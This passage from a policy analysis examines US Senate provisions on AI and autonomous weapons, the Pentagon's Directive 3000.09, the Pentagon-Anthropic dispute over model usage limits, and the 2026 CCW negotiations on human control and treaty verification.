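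The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, would be responsible for realistic testing. The office would have to ensure that systems work as expected against enemies who adapt to them.

The draft bans the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Like the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, the draft's ban covers the decision but not the warnings that inform it.

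### The details in the Coons-Reed bill

The committee based most of its text on a U.S. Senate bill, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026, by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill's detailed provisions differ from the directive in ways that don't appear in the committee's broad principles.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews a weapon | Three senior officials, twice | The research chief, who consults the Vice Chairman before fielding |
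| How long approval lasts | No fixed period | Three years |
| Software that is not a weapon | Not covered | Partly covered, with a doubtful exemption |
| Supervised defence against sudden or mass attacks | Exempt if it protects certain bases, vehicles or vessels | Exempt whatever it protects |
| What exempt systems avoid | The senior review | The review, the general duty of human judgement and the new testing rules |

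The bill's two "levels of human judgment" classify weapons by risk. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no danger to life, and at Level 2 if the danger would be moderate or high. Neither definition specifies how much time, information or authority a person must have. The Pentagon would know which weapons needed the most care, but would still have to work out what "appropriate" judgement meant for each.

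The three-year limit is an improvement for settings that go out of date slowly, such as a description of enemy missiles, but it does little about a base rate that changes overnight. The bill also treats a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon as approved, so it does no more than the directive to resolve the question about thresholds.

Its coverage of software could be a larger change. The research chief would have to review "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which seems to include a targeting platform like Maven. However, the exemptions include systems "that are not weapon systems". The list of exemptions as a whole concerns autonomous weapons, so this item may not be meant to cover targeting software, but a supplier could argue that it does.

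The rules for defensive systems are also weaker than they look. The directive exempts Patriot's automatic mode from the senior review but still requires it to allow appropriate human judgement. The bill would exempt it from both the general duty and the new testing rules, although a separate ban on lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgement would still apply.

One exemption covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. The Secretary of Defense could allow such a weapon after finding it safer and more reliable for its purpose than the supervised alternatives, and after giving Congress's defence committees 30 days to object. The comparison is sensible, because a supervisor who adds delay and catches no errors makes a weapon worse. But it depends on error rates measured in conditions similar to those in which the weapon will be used. A weapon that does better than supervised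 ones on an empty test range might do worse than them near a busy airport.

### Where the bill stands

The defence bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), reached the full Senate on 15 June. Section 1647 deals with policy on autonomous weapons and AI, and section 1653 with human oversight of the use of force. Section 1048 concerns oversight of the Pentagon's rules of engagement, which are themselves settings. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, records that on 23 July senators withdrew a motion to begin debate. They made another on 27 July, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026).

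The committee had approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, and its counterpart in the House of Representatives approved a different version by 44 to 12. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, each chamber must pass its own version, and the two must then negotiate a compromise, approve it and send it to the president. The Senate's provisions could therefore change or disappear in the negotiations. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the House version separately requires updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons.

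Congress has used this annual bill for AI policy before. As the legal research institute LawAI notes, the 2026 act directed senior Pentagon officials to form a committee on the risks of advanced AI and to develop a standard way of assessing the models the department already uses.

### Pressure to move faster

In June 2026, the same month as the committee's vote, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

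Such a cut could make rare faults much harder to rule out. As with the war games, testers need about 3,000 trials without a fault to show that the fault rate is below one in 1,000. With a third of the trials, they could show only that it was below about one in 330. The number of trials would not necessarily fall in proportion to funding, and simulation can replace some of them. But the faults that matter most in a long campaign are rare ones, which small test programmes are worst at finding.

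The administration is also reorganising the forces that would use these weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

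A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. If Congress does not act, according to the memo, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Senate's draft contains its own plan for a robotics command, but accounts differ on whether it would require or only allow the Pentagon to create one. The memo's mission statement stresses rapid production, low cost and "persistent combat power".

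A single command could help manage settings by giving every service the same tested thresholds and spreading corrections quickly, but it could also spread a mistake to all of them at once. Its value depends largely on whether the people who judge its speed also ask it to report errors.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon also clashed with Anthropic, whose model Claude was built into Maven, over the company's limits on how its models are used. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links that dispute to two bans in the Senate's draft. One covers lethal force without appropriate human judgement, and the other the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States.

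A supplier's limits on how the military may use its model are also settings fixed in advance. The company can write them into a contract or train the model to refuse certain requests. The best argument for such limits is that the developer knows the model's weaknesses and can rule out uses where it is unreliable before a commander comes to depend on it. One objection is that a government answers to voters and courts for its use of force, while a private company does not. Another is that a commander may discover a limit only when the model refuses a request during an operation.

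A law would move the decision from a contract to Congress, where both sides could argue about it in public. But the Senate's wording would not fully settle the disagreement over weapons, because the Pentagon would still decide in practice what level of human judgement was appropriate. A company could think that level too low and refuse to supply its model.

### How much the law should demand

Some members of Congress want a firmer legal minimum. The committee took substantial parts of its text, including the idea of ultimate human responsibility, from Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. A law is harder to waive than a directive, and it gives Congress something to enforce. The public might never find out if the Pentagon waives its own senior review in an urgent case.

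It is hard to choose a minimum that does some good. Kelly's bill defines ultimate human responsibility as an ability, which a person can have without the information needed to use it well. The five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would let an operator stop a weapon, but comparing two altitude readings, which would have exposed the false report on the Vincennes, would have taken ten seconds. Even without time for such a check, the ability to stop a weapon can limit the damage after a first mistake, as it apparently did with Patriot in 2003.

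A minimum of this kind applies at the moment of firing. To cover the earlier choices, a law has to regulate what people record, test and approve, as the Senate's draft does in part. The definition of an autonomous weapon also affects how early a law applies. One bill before the U.S. Congress covers weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, whereas Kelly's covers those that can select and engage them. Under the wider definition, an Aegis ship that automatically labelled tracks as hostile could count as an autonomous weapon system even if sailors fired every missile.

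Defenders of the directive prefer a flexible standard that lets designers and commanders decide how much human involvement is needed. CSIS reports that Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy before its 2023 revision, told an interviewer that its basic approach was sound and "very responsible". The technical case for flexibility is strong. A person can usefully examine each target in a planned strike, but not each missile in a mass attack, so a single rule would be either too weak for the planned strike or unworkable for the mass attack. People who choose settings months ahead also have time to test them.

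In principle, the flexible standard governs the choice of settings more than the legal minimum does. In practice, it applies mainly at two points, before development and before fielding, and only to weapons without an exemption. The department also judges its own work. Officials could make the standard easier to check without requiring a person to approve every shot. They could record in each approval the error rate in tests, the share of hostile objects the designers expected, the permitted range of thresholds and the conditions under which the approval would lapse. An inspector could then compare those assumptions with the war in which the weapon was used.

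The third view is that delay leads to deaths. A crew facing a supersonic missile cannot wait for approval, and the directive, the Coons-Reed bill and the five-second proposal all make exceptions for such cases. The main disagreement is over the months that officials spend reviewing a weapon before troops receive it. In November Hegseth issued a corrected memo meant to reform the Pentagon's long approval processes for weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

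Whether a review is worth the delay depends on the weapon. Suppose a new defence against drones would save two lives a month and its review takes six months, so 12 people would die during the wait. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would kill 60 people, a review certain to find it saves six lives on average, fewer than the wait would lose, and the force should field the weapon at once. If the chance is 30 per cent, the review saves 18 lives on average and is worth the delay. Nobody knows the chance precisely, but it is likely to be higher for a new design than for a small change to a proven one. Commanders can sometimes avoid the choice by fielding the weapon in semi-automatic mode, or away from air routes, during the review.

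Speed is most clearly valuable in getting corrections to the people who need them. The directive requires reviewers to confirm that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The corrected software must also reach the crews in time, which did not happen at Dhahran in 1991.

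## The international dispute over human control of weapons

The Pentagon's directive governs only American weapons. Since 2014, governments have discussed international limits in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 its parties agreed to draw up an "instrument" on autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Much of the dispute is about how far a commander may set in advance what a weapon attacks, where and for how long, and whether international law should limit those settings.

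### Legal duties that depend on the moment of attack

The law of war already places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Distinction requires them to attack only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require them to do what is feasible to check the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined it, but most lawyers consider the basic duties binding on every state.

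Proportionality is the hardest to settle in advance because both the military advantage of an attack and the expected harm to civilians can change. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a radar beside a road so that aircraft can fly past safely at ten o'clock. The road is empty at nine, but by half past ten the aircraft have passed and a queue of cars has formed next to the radar. The attack would now bring little advantage and kill many more people, but the radar still matches the description stored in the drone.

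Engineers could program the drone to turn away if it detected more than five people nearby, but that casualty limit would be based on how valuable destroying the radar was at nine o'clock. That value depends on the rest of the campaign, which the drone can't observe.

Distinction can also fail when a target's status changes before the weapon strikes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, wants binding limits on autonomous weapons. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus was a lawful target only because it was carrying soldiers, whereas a tank or a military radar is a military objective by nature.

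If a target has a probability p of losing its military status in any hour, the probability that it has done so after t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^t. The table uses invented rates of 10 per cent an hour for the bus and 0.1 per cent an hour for the radar.

| Target | After 20 minutes | After 6 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus carrying soldiers | 3.5% | 47% | 92% |
| Military radar | 0.03% | 0.6% | 2.4% |

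By these figures, a weapon that spends a whole day searching for radars is less likely to hit a civilian object than one that spends 20 minutes searching for the bus. The calculation covers only whether the target itself is civilian or military. It leaves out the risk to civilians nearby, who can gather beside a radar as easily as beside a bus.

### Meaningful human control and the ICRC's proposal

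Campaigners and many governments want the law to require meaningful human control of weapons, but no treaty defines the term. Its supporters generally mean that the people responsible for an attack know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings to foresee the effects, and can limit or stop them. A person who approves a launch without that knowledge would not meet this standard, but a commander who set tight limits an hour earlier might. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it.

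The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November conference, urges states to preserve human control of weapons. The ICRC's more specific working paper from August supports a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also supports a ban on those that are triggered by a person's presence or whose stored target description represents people. Forces could use other autonomous weapons only against targets that are military objectives by nature.

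The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not pose a serious risk to civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers. A soldier can surrender in a second, so the hourly rates in the table would be far too slow. The ICRC also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons. The main objection to a total ban is that it would cover cases with little risk to civilians, such as an automatic gun guarding a fenced strip that nobody may enter. The gun might still fire at a soldier trying to surrender, and a rule allowing such guns would have to define these places precisely.

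For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wanted the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to keep the detailed measures in its draft text. An earlier version, the group's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what these measures could look like. Each limit in it is a setting that someone fixes before the attack.

| Limit in the 2025 draft | Setting it controls | What an inspector could check from the hardware |
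|---|---|---|
| Types of target | The target descriptions or classes in the software | Which objects the sensor can detect at all |
| Duration | The time at which the weapon must stop | The longest time its fuel or battery allows |
| Area | The boundary on its map | Its maximum range |
| Number of engagements | How many attacks it may make alone | How many munitions it carries |
| Changes during a mission | Whether the system may alter its own parameters | Almost nothing |

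The draft contains no figures, so one force could set the duration at 20 minutes and another at 30 days, and both could claim to have limited it. A treaty with this wording would require a limit but leave the commander or the designer to choose its value.

Limits of this kind have support beyond campaigners. A 2023 experts' report recommended limiting the types of target and the duration and scope of an operation, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Governments disagree more about whether such limits should become law.

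### What governments want

In September 2025, Brazil told the Group of Governmental Experts of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), on behalf of 42 countries, that the experts' draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Within a year, the number of countries in support had grown to over 70 (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts 66 parties to the convention among them, just over half of the 128.

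The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records governments giving their reasons at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Austria wanted legal clarity instead of many national interpretations of the same law. New Zealand argued that a binding treaty would last, create common obligations and improve compliance. Brazil called for a new protocol to the convention and rejected another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate.

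Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It holds that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that such weapons could reduce the harm war does to civilians. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

The United States praised the experts' work on human judgement and wanted more time to clarify how existing law applies. It expected this to require a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year, and suggested subgroups for specific legal or technical issues. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they meet their obligations.

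India wanted structured discussion to continue. It did not want rules that would stigmatise a new technology or hold back legitimate research, and it pointed out that states face different threats. China supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. Britain also wanted a mandate with broad support, drawing on legal, military and technical expertise. At the experts' session a few days earlier, it had stressed that any text must be legally and operationally sound (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Israel opposed a binding treaty, according to Mills's *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (2026).

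Russia's claim about reducing harm is plausible for some weapons. A missile designed not to hit anything carrying a civilian transponder code could be safer than a frightened crew. Because the claim is about error rates, a government that makes it could publish those rates for its own weapons, with and without automatic firing. The argument that existing law is enough is stronger. The three duties apply to a drone as much as to a rifle, and the 2025 draft mostly restates them. The draft goes further in that it would require a commander to fix a time, an area and a number of attacks, which the general duties do not mention.

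### From the experts' report to the November decision

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after removing much of what treaty supporters wanted. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, deleted a paragraph on making and transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully, because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language and "should" might have weakened existing duties. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that Belgium had warned earlier in the year against a "consensus spree" of deletions.

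Brazil regretted that the final version had dropped the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable, and the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. France listed other omissions, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. The United States said the experts needed more time to decide when modifications require a review. Without a rule on modifications, a military could change a weapon's thresholds after its review and use it in war without reviewing it again.

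Support for a treaty was broad outside the expert group. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject on 29 October. Seven countries wanted negotiators to submit a draft treaty in 2027, and Peru's ambassador proposed 2028 as a compromise.

The conference opened on 16 November and ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account of the last night. It was published by Lex International, a legal advocacy group that favours a treaty. Under the draft on screen at about two in the morning, states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both pieces of wording. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced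 "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

States therefore have until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A later meeting could adopt the result as a binding protocol, but any party could block it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half empty. The decision goes further than the previous mandate to formulate "elements" because it commits states to work on a text, but it does not commit any of them to accept that text.

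Løvold concludes that governments that want a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW, as states did with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after failing to agree within it. Singapore objects that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build autonomous weapons stayed out. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned against splitting the work between forums. Treaty supporters can answer that the mine ban changed what many armies bought, even though the largest military powers never joined. But in 2025 five countries that border Russia began to withdraw from the ban, so a rule adopted in safer times may not survive a new threat.

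### Can an inspector verify a setting?

Arms control inspectors have mostly counted things that take months to build, such as missile silos, but they can't count settings such as a threshold or a firing mode. Two physically identical drones may differ only in whether an operator has to approve each target, and a crew may be able to change that setting in minutes.

Suppose a treaty allowed 12 surprise inspections a year and a state used a forbidden mode on ten days. If the crews left the mode on during inspections, inspectors would have about a 28 per cent chance of catching them at least once (1 − (355/365)^12). But the crews could switch it off while the inspectors were still at the gate. The ten days would also probably fall in a war, when the state would not let inspectors in.

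The experts' definition of an autonomous weapon partly avoids this problem. In a United Nations transcript of their last day, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A weapon with an automatic mode would therefore count even if its crew always used the semi-automatic one. An inspector would only need to show that the mode existed. But a software update can add such a mode overnight to a drone that already has a camera, a computer and a warhead.

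Physical limits are easier to check. A drone whose battery lasts 20 minutes cannot search all day, and a seeker that detects only radar emissions cannot hunt people. A treaty could put its firmest limits on features like these. This would do little to enforce the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, because the same camera can recognise trucks or soldiers depending on its software.

States could also check settings after an attack instead of before it. Each weapon would record its software version, threshold, mode and inputs. At regular intervals, the state would give an outside body a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code calculated from its contents that does not reveal them. If an attack were later investigated, the state would hand over the record, and investigators could recalculate the fingerprint to see whether anyone had altered the record since. The method can't prove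 that the original entries were true or that every weapon kept a record, and a state could refuse to hand one over. But it would still make secretly lowering a threshold and later denying it risky.

Some governments may not accept even this. Turkey stated on the experts' last day that nothing in their report should require it to share source code or training data. It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. Fingerprints would keep the code secret in ordinary times, but an investigation would require the state to reveal at least some of the settings.

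Treaty supporters can reply that the law of war has rarely depended on inspectors. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system. Governments put such rules into military manuals, and lawyers apply them when they review new weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2026) notes that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires its parties to do these reviews. A treaty would give the reviewers a more precise standard, and engineers would know what to build.

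This is a good answer for armed forces that intend to obey the law, but it does less to reassure a government that expects its rival to switch to automatic firing on the first day of a war. That government may prepare to do the same, regardless of any agreements the two have signed.

### Weapons and the software that chooses targets

Many of the settings in this dispute are in the systems used to choose targets, not in the weapon. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates chosen by staff is not autonomous under most definitions, even if software found the coordinates. Limits on the missile's search time or target types would not have corrected the outdated record reported at Minab. A ban on weapons triggered by sensing a person would not cover a bomb that an officer aims at a house because Lavender gave someone a high score.

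The definition adopted in September might extend further than that. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines its wording, which describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new wording had the same meaning, but the article questions this. In a network where one sensor finds a target, a program checks it and any of several weapons attacks it, each part might count as a component of an autonomous weapon and might need a legal review under Article 36.

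Targeting software could still fall outside the definition if humans approve its targets. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. A category from which the system picks individual targets does not qualify. It is doubtful that officers who approve a program's list of names after checking each for a few seconds have determined the group themselves.

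Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged states to keep the definition broad, so that the rules could deal with growing autonomy wherever it appears. However, a review that covers every sensor and database in a network could become too large for anyone to do well. States could instead write a separate rule for targeting software that applies whether or not the weapon is autonomous. It would require staff to record how old each entry is, what score a person received and how long the reviewer spent on it.
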